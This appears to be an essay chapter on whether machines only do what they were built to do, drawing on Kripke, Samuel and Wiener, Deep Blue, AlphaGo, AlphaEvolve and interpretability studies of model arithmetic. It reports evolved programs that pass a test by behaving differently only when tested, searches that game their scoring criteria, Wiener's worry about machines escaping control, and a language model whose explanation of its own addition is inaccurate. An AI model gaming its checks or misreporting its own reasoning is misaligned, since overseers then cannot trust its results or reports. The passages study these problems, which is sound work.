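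The Pentium suggests one reply to Kripke. Tim Coe, an engineer, studied the chip's wrong answers and worked out from them how it divided and which table entries must be wrong. Later examination of the transistors showed that the table's upper edge follows the wrong sloping line. Anyone who knows the mathematics can recognise it as a division table with a mistake in it, without asking Intel. The parts of a calculator are similar evidence that it adds, even though its answers fit both rules. Each column of digits adds and carries in the same way, the error sign appears because there is no ninth column, and no part is there to produce a 5.

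Kripke could accept all this. The parts may show which description is simplest, but a simple description is not a standard that the device ought to meet, and without such a standard the five zeros in the table are neither right nor wrong. The reply is therefore a better account of what a device does than of what counts as a mistake. To call an output a mistake, people still have to bring in a specification or a purpose.

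Kripke's appeal to intentions is also open to his sceptic's question, which was originally about people. If nothing about a person settles that they mean addition, Intel's engineers cannot settle it for a chip. For people, the book's solution is to appeal to a community, whose members can say that someone means addition by "plus" if that person's answers agree with theirs often enough. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) also traces the standards of language to its social function, and treats rules as models of regularities in behaviour. But a calculator's answers agree with ours too, so it is not obvious why this solution should apply to people but not to machines.

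The essay in Plough tries to explain why. It accepts that people have finite memories and make mistakes, but argues that they understand what a number is. The author's children stopped asking how high he could count at about six or seven, once they understood that there is no highest number. The essay also argues that if people did arithmetic as computers do, there could be a whole number between 5 and 6 that nobody was able to notice, which is absurd. This difference is real if people do have this understanding. But the essay concedes that nobody knows in detail how a mind comes to have a concept, so the essay cannot show that a machine could never have one.

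*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning* (2026) applies the argument to language models, which learn from a finite record of how people have used words. It is even harder to say what anyone specified for a trained network, because nobody wrote rules for its answers.

### Whether the premise separates devices from agents

The calculator argument needs a sense of "built to do" that applies to calculators but not to agents. The physical reading fails because it is true of people as well. Turing distinguished rules of conduct, such as stopping at red lights, from laws of behaviour, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". A person can be conscious of a rule of conduct and act on it. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to the body, and they hold whether or not the person knows them. Someone whose body follows these laws can still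 decide to stop at a red light.

People usually credit the best-known reply of this kind to Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research. Creative Computing's *Can Computers Think?* (1977) reprints it as the words of "a well-known researcher". He accepted that a computer never goes beyond its program, and called this "indubitably true", but he denied that the usual conclusions follow. He argued that humans too think, learn and create because of a program, one that comes from their biology and changes with experience. If a computer does these things, it will also be because of its program. Such a program would make the computer's behaviour depend on the task, the goal and signs of progress, instead of prescribing the same steps whatever happened. It would also diagnose its own failures and make changes to do better.

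Simon's reply depends on using "program" to mean whatever inside something makes it behave as it does. People have a program in that sense, but the claim is then the same as the physical reading. They don't have one in the narrower sense of a set of instructions that somebody wrote, so a defender of the wide conclusion can answer Simon by pointing to where the program came from. Nobody designed a child's biology to do sums, whereas somebody wrote a calculator's instructions for that purpose. The philosopher James Ross, whom Plough quotes, wrote that a machine "adds the way puppets walk".

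This is the best answer to Simon, because it identifies a difference between people and calculators that his comparison leaves out. But it means that the device's doing what it was built to do is no longer enough to establish the wide conclusion. That conclusion also depends on the claim that a purpose supplied by somebody else cannot be the device's own, and this claim about agency needs its own defence.

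Ross's comparison also suits some programs better than others. A puppeteer controls each movement, and Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, described the earliest programs in similar terms in *Why People Think Computers Can't*. He called this "do now" programming because it forces programmers to imagine everything the program will do from one moment to the next. In the late 1950s Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw built the General Problem Solver, which worked differently. Its rules took the form "if the difference between what you have and what you want is of a certain kind, try to reduce it by a certain method", so the programmers did not have to choose each step in advance. But they still wrote the rules, and people gave the program its problems, so a critic can say it was pursuing people's purposes.

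The program, specification and purpose readings can be false because they are more informative than the physical one. The program reading was false of the 386 when it multiplied wrongly, and the specification reading was false of the Pentium. Neither failure made the chip more of an agent. If doing what it was built to do kept a calculator from being an agent, a broken calculator would be a little closer to agency than a working one, which nobody believes.

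Meeting a specification also does not rule out agency. A clerk who does exactly what the job description says is still an agent. A defender of the wide conclusion will correctly point out that nobody built the clerk, but this objection again relies on where a purpose came from, not on the match between behaviour and specification.

### The claim that AI is "just math"

People sometimes dismiss the idea that AI systems have agency by saying they are "just math". This is a version of the physical reading, because it assumes that a low-level description of a system settles what the whole system can be. *Aren't AIs "just math"?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book about the dangers of AI, compares this to saying that humans are "just biochemistry". Strictly, an AI system is a physical machine whose operations people can describe mathematically, and it can affect the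 world through whatever reads or connects to its outputs. The parts also don't have to resemble the whole, just as a picture of flowers is still a picture of flowers when a computer stores it as 1s and 0s.

The slogan that machines are nothing but math is in tension with Kripke's argument. If the physical facts do not settle which function a machine computes, then the machine's parts alone do not make what it does math, and people have to interpret it that way. The essay in Plough goes further and claims that computers cannot do math. People use both the slogan and this claim to deny that machines have minds.

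The comparison with biochemistry does not show that any AI system is an agent. A pocket calculator is also a physical machine that people can describe mathematically, and a kidney stone is chemistry as much as a brain is, so these descriptions cannot distinguish agents from non-agents. The word "just" adds the claim that nothing else about the system matters, much as "only" added a claim that Lovelace had not made. To support that claim, someone would have to examine how the arithmetic in a particular system is organised and what it makes the system do.

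## Surprising results from programs that search

Unlike a pocket calculator, a program that searches uses its arithmetic to work out possible actions, score each one and pick the best. A programmer can write every line of such a program without knowing which action it will pick.

### How a program finds a move

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, spent years of his spare time on a program that played checkers (draughts). *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* describes how the program chose a move. Samuel gave it the rules, and it worked out every legal move from the current position, the possible replies, the answers to those replies, and so on. It then scored the resulting positions by adding up several measurements, such as how many more pieces it had than its opponent and how freely its pieces could move. Each measurement had a weight, a number that set how much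 it counted.

The program could not simply head for the position with the highest score, because the opponent could prevent it from getting there. Suppose move A leads to a score of +8 after one reply and −3 after another, while move B leads to +2 or +1. An opponent trying to keep the program's score low will choose the replies that give −3 and +1, so the program plays B. This method is called minimax. Samuel's program usually looked at least three moves ahead, and up to twenty when pieces were being captured, and took about 30 seconds a move.

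Samuel's checkers program could not look ahead to the end of the game, so it used a score as a substitute for knowing who would win. Samuel estimated that exploring every path would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three billion choices a second.

Samuel supplied the rules, the scoring and the method of comparison, but not the moves. Each move followed from what he had supplied, just as 100,010,002 followed from the setting of Babbage's wheels. Samuel would have had to carry out the search himself to know a move beforehand.

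He also had the program adjust its own weights. It saved the score it gave a position and, at its next turn, compared that with the score it got by looking ahead from the new position. If the later score was higher, the first had probably been too low, so the program gave more weight to the measurements that had counted in its favour. It used 16 measurements at a time and kept 22 in reserve. When a measurement had been the least useful eight times, the program moved it to the bottom of the reserve list and tried another. The program practised against a second version of itself, whose weights stayed fixed during each game. If the learning version won, the second version took over its weights.

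Changing the weights can change the move. The mathematician Norbert Wiener discussed Samuel's program in a book of the 1960s about machines and religion. Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc*, gave the example of weights for command of the board, mobility and number of pieces that might be 10, 3 and 2 instead of 9, 4 and 4. Here is how two made-up positions would score:

| Position | Command | Mobility | Pieces | Score with 9, 4, 4 | Score with 10, 3, 2 |
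|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 7 |

A program with the first set of weights would aim for the second position, and one with the second set would aim for the first position. Nobody needs to have chosen between the positions or even thought of them.

Samuel did not let the program change the measurement of piece advantage. The experimenter had to decide whether having more pieces was good or bad, because this was in effect one of the instructions that defined the task. With the sign reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose, and learning would make it better at losing. Samuel therefore built in the criterion, but not the answers or most of the weights.

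Samuel reported that, in 8 or 10 hours of play, a computer could learn in this way to beat the person who wrote its program.

### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Wiener, who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in *Science* in May 1960. Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and attacked the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. His main evidence was the checkers program. People who had played against such programs told him that the programs showed originality, both in tactics that nobody had foreseen and in the weighting of their strategy.

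Wiener worried mostly that people would understand a machine's actions too late to prevent the damage. He allowed that they may in principle be able to understand anything a machine does eventually, but the machine may finish its task long before then. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that had learned to fight a nuclear war by playing war games might win on points but sacrifice the nation's survival, if the rules for winning did not match what people wanted.

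Samuel replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will and that, except for occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are those its programmer specified in advance, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. He thought anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

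Samuel made this denial even though his own program had beaten him. He knew exactly how much he had put into it. He had chosen the game, the goal and the list of measurements, and he admitted that he had found no satisfactory way for the program to invent measurements for itself. He could also step in by hand and return the program to an earlier state if its learning went wrong. A person can lose a game to a program and still be able to stop it, which counts against Wiener's claim that such machines "most definitely escape" from their makers' completely effective control.

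The program's success was also limited. Samuel was no checkers expert, by his own account, and Wiener reported that Samuel could beat the program again after a little more instruction and practice. Samuel's later paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, describes a much stronger version that still could not outplay masters. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the program never lived up to its publicity, which gave many people the false impression that checkers had been solved.

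Wiener was right, though, that Samuel had not foreseen all of his program's new habits. Wiener granted that in one sense Samuel had built all the program's unexpected intelligence into it, but argued that if Samuel had foreseen those habits, he should have had no difficulty in beating it. This reasoning doesn't quite hold, because a player may know an opponent's habits and still calculate too slowly to exploit them. But Samuel's paper supports the conclusion. He wrote the learning procedure because he did not know the right weights.

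The two men could therefore agree about the program and still disagree about what "put in" meant. Samuel put in a procedure, and the procedure produced the weights and moves. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in *Fortune*, made a point similar to Samuel's, that a computer's conclusions are the logical consequences of its data and program. That is true of Samuel's program, but nobody had worked out those consequences in advance.

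Samuel's phrase "subsidiary intentions" obscures the difference between specifying a goal and specifying the means to it. Samuel intended the program to win and specified that goal in advance, but he did not specify the means. When the program gave up a piece to gain mobility, its search had found the sacrifice as a means to winning, and Samuel may have had no intention about that piece. One can still call the sacrifice his subsidiary intention, but then "intention" no longer means something he had in mind.

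Samuel's claim that the machine has no will is a form of the wide conclusion. He argues that anyone who denies it must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion. Wiener would have accepted neither. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) explains that cybernetics saw no essential difference between a person's intentional movements and those of a torpedo following its target, since both use feedback to correct their course. On that view, a purpose can have a mechanical explanation and still be real. To reject this view, Samuel needed a reason beyond knowing how his own program worked.

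Samuel (1981) had not changed his mind. In draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, he called Wiener's later fear of automation almost paranoid and complained that his followers blamed the computer for "man's failings". He had a point about blame, because people chose the bottle factory's target and would choose the rules of the war game. But Wiener's examples require only a badly chosen criterion and a search that works faster than people can follow, so they hold even if the machine has no will.

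### Deep Blue in 1997

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in New York. It was a search program that could examine about 200 million positions a second. Two of its surprises became famous, and writers have often confused them.

Deep Blue's odd move in game 1 was its 44th. It was already losing, and it moved a rook to a square where the rook did nothing to stop Kasparov's advancing pawns. Kasparov pushed a pawn to within one square of becoming a queen, and the Deep Blue team resigned.

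Fifteen years later the statistician Nate Silver offered an explanation in his book *The Signal and the Noise*, after interviewing Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers. Coldewey's *Glitch may have helped supercomputer beat chess champ in historic match* reports that the engineers wrongly thought they had fixed a bug that made the program pick a move at random when it was cornered. Silver argued that Kasparov could not make sense of the move and took it as a sign of superior intelligence, as if the machine had searched far enough ahead to find something he could not.

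The bug is much better established than its influence on the match. Campbell worked on the machine, so he is a good witness to the bug, but he had less direct knowledge of Kasparov's thoughts and said only that the bug "may have made Kasparov misunderstand the capabilities of Deep Blue". In a University of Houston radio talk, Boyd (2015) said that nobody will ever fully understand how the move affected Kasparov's play. ChessBase's *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* quotes Silver's remark that the move was "so bad that Kasparov thought it was good", but invites readers to check this against a 1997 analysis by the grandmaster John Nunn.

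Game 2 brought a different kind of surprise. According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, Kasparov offered a "poisoned" pawn, bait that computers of the time usually took. Deep Blue declined it and kept control of the position, which made Kasparov suspect that a human player had helped. IBM denied this and later published the machine's logs. Kasparov also resigned this game, which he could have drawn, as his supporters found when they analysed it that night (UALR Public Radio, 2014).

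A *Wired* article by Finley shows how easily the two surprises can be confused. It notes that people disagree about whether the odd move came late in game 1 or early in game 2, and attributes the move to the bug. It then quotes the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan praising an "incredibly refined move, of defending while ahead". His description cannot apply to the 44th move of game 1, because Deep Blue was far behind and about to resign. It fits the play in game 2, where nobody on the team has reported a bug.

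A search program can avoid a trap without suspecting one. It plays a quiet move instead of taking a pawn if the quiet move leads to positions that score better. This can look like judgement to an opponent who expected it to take the pawn. The team that wrote the scoring, with help from the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, deserves much of the credit for such a move, even though none of them chose it during the game.

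The random rook move fits badly into Samuel's account of machines. People saw an intention in it, but neither the machine nor a programmer had intended it. Samuel had made an exception for malfunctions, but the computer had not broken down. It was carrying out instructions that people had written, and the result was something none of them wanted. A fault and a well-founded plan had surprised the same expert within two days, and he could not tell from the moves alone which was which.

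### AlphaGo's move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Delacroix used its 37th move in the second game as her example of a surprise that changes how people see a subject. The move placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Players usually avoid this move so early because it lets the opponent take solid territory along the edge, and some commentators at first thought it was a mistake.

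Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, described how AlphaGo combined two neural networks with search. One network, trained on about 30 million positions from human games, suggested moves and could predict an expert's next move 57% of the time. The other estimated the chance of winning from a given position. The search used the first network to decide which moves to look at first, then explored what might follow and used the second network to help judge the results. A move that looked unlikely at the start could still be rated best after the search.

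Move 37 was one of these results. David Silver, who led the research, checked the program's figures after the game and told *Wired* that AlphaGo had calculated the chance of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000. For an observer with the same expectations, the move carried about 13.3 bits of surprisal. But the figure was the chance of a human playing the move, not of AlphaGo playing it. Someone who could see the results of AlphaGo's search would have found the move much less surprising.

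In the fourth game, Lee's 78th move turned the game in his favour. DeepMind's team found that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000, the same as for AlphaGo's own surprising move. Everyone agrees that Lee is an agent, but not because his move was improbable, so the same figure cannot show whether AlphaGo is one.

Delacroix distinguishes two kinds of autonomy that bear on whether AlphaGo deserves credit for move 37. A pupil who has mastered long division has operational autonomy, and so does a computer that can play chess. Creative autonomy requires the ability to question and change rules or conventions. Which of these a player changes matters because, as Wiener pointed out, the rules of a game are quite different from the accepted maxims of good play. AlphaGo could not change the rules of Go, but it played against a maxim that generations of experts had taught,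 and experts reconsidered the maxim after seeing the result.

Whether that counts as questioning a convention depends on what questioning requires. AlphaGo did not need to represent the maxim as something people believed. It had learned that people rarely play such moves, and its search selected this one anyway because of the positions it led to. DeepMind's researchers had built the method that found the move, and thousands of human players had supplied the games AlphaGo first learned from, but none of them planned the move or could have predicted it.

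### Creatures that evolve inside a computer

Digital evolution is a form of search that doesn't look ahead. A program makes many copies of a design with small random changes, scores them, keeps the better ones and repeats the process. The people who run it write the scoring rule, much as Samuel fixed the sign of the piece advantage.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2020) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of unexpected results. One comes from Karl Sims, who in 1994 evolved simulated creatures made of blocks. He wanted them to walk or run, so he scored them by how fast they moved along the ground during a short test. Some evolved into tall, stiff towers that fell over, because a falling tower moves quickly for a while. Sims had to change the test to let creatures fall before the scoring began.

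Charles Ofria was studying small self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Each time a program mutated, his system tested the mutant separately and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The copying rate held steady at first, then began to rise. Ofria eventually found that the test always used the same inputs. Programs had evolved that passed the test because they stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs, but copied themselves quickly the rest of the time.

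Selection explains why these programs played dead, without any intention to deceive Ofria or any belief about him or his test. Mutants that copied quickly during the test were eliminated, so those that happened to stop copying there survived and multiplied. When Ofria then varied the inputs, selection favoured programs that did the work for faster copying only some of the time, at random, so that some of them passed the test.

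Both cases resemble Wiener's war game, in which a machine wins on points at the expense of what people cared about. Sims and Ofria each set a criterion, and the search met it in a way they had not wanted. Neither man planned the result, though each deserves some credit for working out what had happened. We can't estimate from the collection how often searches go this way, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories. But it does show that a search can find a gap between what people score and what they want, even when nothing in the search represents that gap.

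### AlphaEvolve and the 48 multiplications

The most recent of these cases comes from mathematics. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Multiplying two four-by-four matrices in the usual way takes 64 multiplications of single numbers, along with some additions. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A four-by-four matrix can be treated as a two-by-two matrix whose entries are two-by-two matrices, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

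Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, reported a method that takes 48 multiplications when the matrix entries may be complex numbers, which include the square root of −1. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that combines evolution with language models. The models propose changes to code, an automatic test runs and scores the code, and the better versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found the 48 multiplications indirectly, by searching for improvements to a program that itself searched for them.

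The result is easier to judge than a move in Go, because anyone can expand the formulas with algebra and check that they give the right product, whatever process produced them. Whether it set a record depends on which methods and which kind of arithmetic are compared. In 1970 Abraham Waksman published a method that needs only 46 multiplications for four-by-four matrices of ordinary or complex numbers. But it relies on the fact that *ab* equals *ba*, which is generally false when *a* and *b* are matrices, so Waksman's method, unlike Strassen's, can't be applied to blocks within a larger matrix. The record of 49, which had stood since 1969, was for methods that can be applied to blocks. Even among these, an earlier DeepMind program, AlphaTensor, had reached 47 in 2022 for arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1 and counts 1 + 1 as 0.

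Saving one multiplication matters because the method can be applied at every level when a large matrix is divided into smaller blocks. The number of multiplications for an *n*-by-*n* matrix grows roughly as *n* to the power 2.807 with Strassen's method, and as *n* to the power 2.792 with a 48-multiplication method. In theory, the number grows even more slowly with other methods known for decades, but they are impractical.

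People chose the problem and the test and built the system that ran the search, but nobody at DeepMind knew the 48 multiplications before AlphaEvolve produced them. It is natural to say that AlphaEvolve found them. That need not imply agency, since a metal detector can find a coin that its owner did not know was there. But it does mean that the makers deserve credit for the search method rather than the result, as Samuel did.

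Within weeks, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) showed that the complex numbers were unnecessary. Their paper, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, starts from AlphaEvolve's formulas and uses known symmetries of the problem to produce a method that needs only ordinary fractions. This more general result depends on both the machine's search and their mathematics.

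## How trained systems differ from calculators

Samuel let his checkers program adjust its own weights, but he had chosen the feature of the board that each weight applied to. He could read the list of weights afterwards and see which features counted most. The developers of a language model have no such list, because training sets billions of parameters that nobody has labelled. Even so, people often compare language models with calculators, including some people who sell language models.

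### "A calculator for words"

On 12 June 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to about 700 students at Keio University in Tokyo, according to the university's *Open Dialogue Session Held Between OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and Keio Students* (2023). The Japan Times (2023) reported that he called ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, "sort of like a calculator for words" and thought take-home essays would probably never be quite the same again.

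Altman's calculator comparison was about how teachers adapt to a new tool, and it implied nothing about how either machine works or whether either is an agent. Startup Daily's *A simple ‘words calculator’?*, an essay republished from The Conversation, quotes him recalling that people once wanted to ban calculators because pupils would cheat with them. He did not always hold to the comparison. In an interview that The Singju Post transcribed, the interviewer recalled that people with calculators had moved on to harder problems, and asked whether something different was happening now. Altman replied, "It's different," and said that some people use ChatGPT to avoid thinking and others use it to think more than ever.

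The essay in Startup Daily lists five objections to comparing language models with calculators. Several concern the models' effects or how companies make them, such as their demand for electricity and the low-paid workers in Kenya who sifted through traumatising material. These would matter just as much if the models worked exactly like calculators. Two others concern the machines themselves. A calculator computes a function from clearly defined inputs, so 888 ÷ 8 gives 111, while a language model may invent a legal case. Unlike a calculator, which only does arithmetic, a language model also has no particular domain. Willison, a software developer, similarly argues that people know what a calculator is for and how it should respond to each key, but a chatbot's uses are open-ended and nobody has specified them.

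Boykis (2024), in *Why are we using LLMs as calculators?*, objects that any calculator gives 4 for 2 + 2, while the answer from a large language model (LLM) can vary. Part of this variation is superficial, because it comes from how each word is picked. The network calculates a probability for each possible next word, and a separate step then picks one, often at random with more probable words favoured. If that step always takes the most probable word, the same model running in the same way should give the same answer every time. Like the die in Turing's computers, the random choice is an element that builders can add or leave out.

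Boykis's more fundamental objection is that the two machines reach their answers in radically different ways. She describes the model as looking up the answer in an enormous table, with the result depending on how often "2+2" appeared in its training text. Researchers who have examined how such models work internally confirm that they differ from calculators, but have found much more than a table of sums.

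### How training works

A very small example shows the procedure. Suppose someone wants a machine that adds two numbers, *a* and *b*, and gives it this formula:

output = *w*₁ × *a* + *w*₂ × *b*

The parameters *w*₁ and *w*₂ both start at 0.5. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Predict. For 2 + 3, the formula gives 2.5.
2. Measure the error. The right answer is 5, so the output is 2.5 too low.
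3. Adjust the parameters. A common rule adds a small fraction of the error, times the input, to each one. With a fraction of 0.05, *w*₁ becomes 0.75 and *w*₂ becomes 0.875, and the formula now gives 4.125.
4. Repeat with another sum.

After training on enough different sums of small numbers, the machine has both parameters close to 1 and can add. The person who set it up wrote the formula and the adjustment rule and supplied the examples, but never set either parameter to 1.

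The machine's answers depend on the examples used to train it. If the only training sum is 2 + 3, the parameters settle at about 0.88 and 1.08. The machine then gives 5 for 2 + 3 but about 4.8 for 3 + 2. Its error on the training example is zero, so the training procedure makes no further changes.

Developers train a language model with the same loop, using an enormous amount of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The error is usually measured as the surprisal of the token that actually came next, calculated from the model's probabilities, so the error is larger when the model gave that token a lower probability. The training program uses calculus to work out how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, then shifts all the parameters slightly in the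 direction that lowers it.

According to Boykis, developers then train the model further on examples of following instructions, and after that on people's rankings of its answers. The result is a file of parameters, which normally stay fixed while people use the model.

Engineers write the program that runs the training loop, decide how many layers the network has and what each layer multiplies and adds, and choose the training text and the measure of error. They don't write rules for addition, French grammar or declining a request. If the finished model can do these things, the ability comes from its parameter values.

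### Turing on teaching a machine

Turing had a practical reason for wanting machines to learn. In his 1950 paper, he estimated that he could write about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish a program good enough for his test, and he wrote that "some more expeditious method seems desirable." He suggested writing a much simpler program, comparable to a child's mind, and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He had taught one such machine a few things, but said his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

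Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the user tries to keep a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. Given the teacher's ignorance, it seemed strange to him to say that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

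Turing also considered how a learning machine's rules could change if they are supposed to describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that the rules that change have "only an ephemeral validity", and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. The small adding machine has both fixed and changing rules. Its formula and its adjustment rule never change, while *w*₁ and *w*₂ change with every example. The fixed rules alone don't determine the machine's answer to 3 + 2, which also depends on the examples it has had.

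### One sum in two machines

The difference is easiest to see in a sum that both kinds of machine can do. In binary notation 36 is 100100 and 59 is 111011. A binary adder, a standard circuit in computing devices, works through the columns from right to left:

| | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 59 | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Carry from the right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
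| Sum | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The circuit outputs a 1 in each column if an odd number of the column's inputs are 1, and it carries a 1 if at least two are. Here only the 32s column produces a carry, and the result is 1011111, or 64 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 95. An engineer decided what each part should do, and anyone with the circuit diagram can say what every wire is for.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released by the AI company Anthropic in October 2024, does the same sum. A single neuron in such a network usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, which makes it hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate parts of the first, using 30 million "features", many of which respond to something people can recognise, such as a number ending in 9. They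 traced how these features influenced one another in producing an answer, then altered some of them in the original model to see whether its output changed as they predicted. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer. Its features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Its features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the model gives 95. A child adding on paper gets the 9 in the tens place by carrying a 1, whereas Haiku, on this account, gets it from the rough estimate, which favours 95 over 85.

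No engineer at Anthropic designed either path. When the researchers asked the model how it had got its answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added up the tens. That is the method taught in schools, but it does not match what the researchers had traced. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them in a different way. This is a single case, but it shows that asking a chatbot why it did something may not produce an accurate explanation.

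The feature for "6 and 9" also responds in text with no visible sum. One example is a list of references that includes volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for the "9 and 9" feature, the model predicted 1998. Another example is a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to add about 39 minutes to a starting time of 6 minutes past. A table of sums copied from the training text would not help in either case. The model seems to have memorised sums of single digits, as people do, but it uses them in many settings.

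Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that these findings have limits. Their method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are among those successes. The second network imitates the first imperfectly, and their diagrams simplify it further. The experiments with altered features are good evidence that the two paths exist, but other parts of the model may also contribute to the answer.

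### Circles and rules of thumb

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports how three models with downloadable parameters did on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. A pocket calculator with GPT-J's error rate would be broken, but GPT-J was working normally. Turing had expected something like this. He thought that learned processes never give complete certainty, so a learning machine would show human fallibility without being specially coached to.

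Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent a number partly by its position along a line and partly by its position on several circles. The circles go round once every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. Together, the line and the circles form a kind of spiral, or helix. To add two numbers, a model can add their angles, much as someone adds hours on a clock face. For 36 + 59 it works out like this:

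| Numbers per turn | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum, less full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is at or near 95 |

To test whether GPT-J uses this representation, they changed the first number in a sum, then overwrote the model's internal values for that number with the values the helix formula gives for the original one. If the model relies on the helix, this should push it back towards the original answer. At its most effective, the replacement raised the score of that answer by 7.21 points on average. Restoring the model's own original values raised it by 8.34 points, while a formula with just as many terms but no circles raised it by only 3.09. The helix therefore captures most of what the model uses in addition.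 The formula worked less well in some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helices for the two input numbers and for their sum, and identified the layers where the model turns the first two into the third. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identity cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, but they could not isolate this important step.

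Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had described the same abilities quite differently. They studied four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and reported their main results for Llama3-8B. They first identified the parts of the network that, by their measure, accounted for 96% of its arithmetic performance. In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5% of the total, did most of the arithmetic. Many of these neurons follow a simple rule of thumb. For example, one becomes active in subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range a little more likely. For 226 − 68, it makes 158 more likely, but also 157 and 159. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number, and together they make 158 more likely than its neighbours.

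An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to a rule of this kind. To check that the rules mattered, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on sums the rule applied to, and by less on other sums. In saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of its training, the rules built up gradually, and the model's accuracy depended on them in every copy. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than a proper algorithm or memorised sums.

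One team found a definite method and the other found none, although they studied some of the same models. Their accounts are closer than the papers' titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even numbers could be responding to one side of the circle that repeats every two numbers, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that their formula described the important neurons in GPT-J fairly well. They also allow that the clock method may be only one of several that a model combines. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether such a combination counts as an algorithm. This question would not come up for a calculator, because its engineers could say which algorithm they had used.

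### Newer findings on learned arithmetic

According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic is still an open problem. Two other papers from 2026 explain some of the models' arithmetic mistakes.

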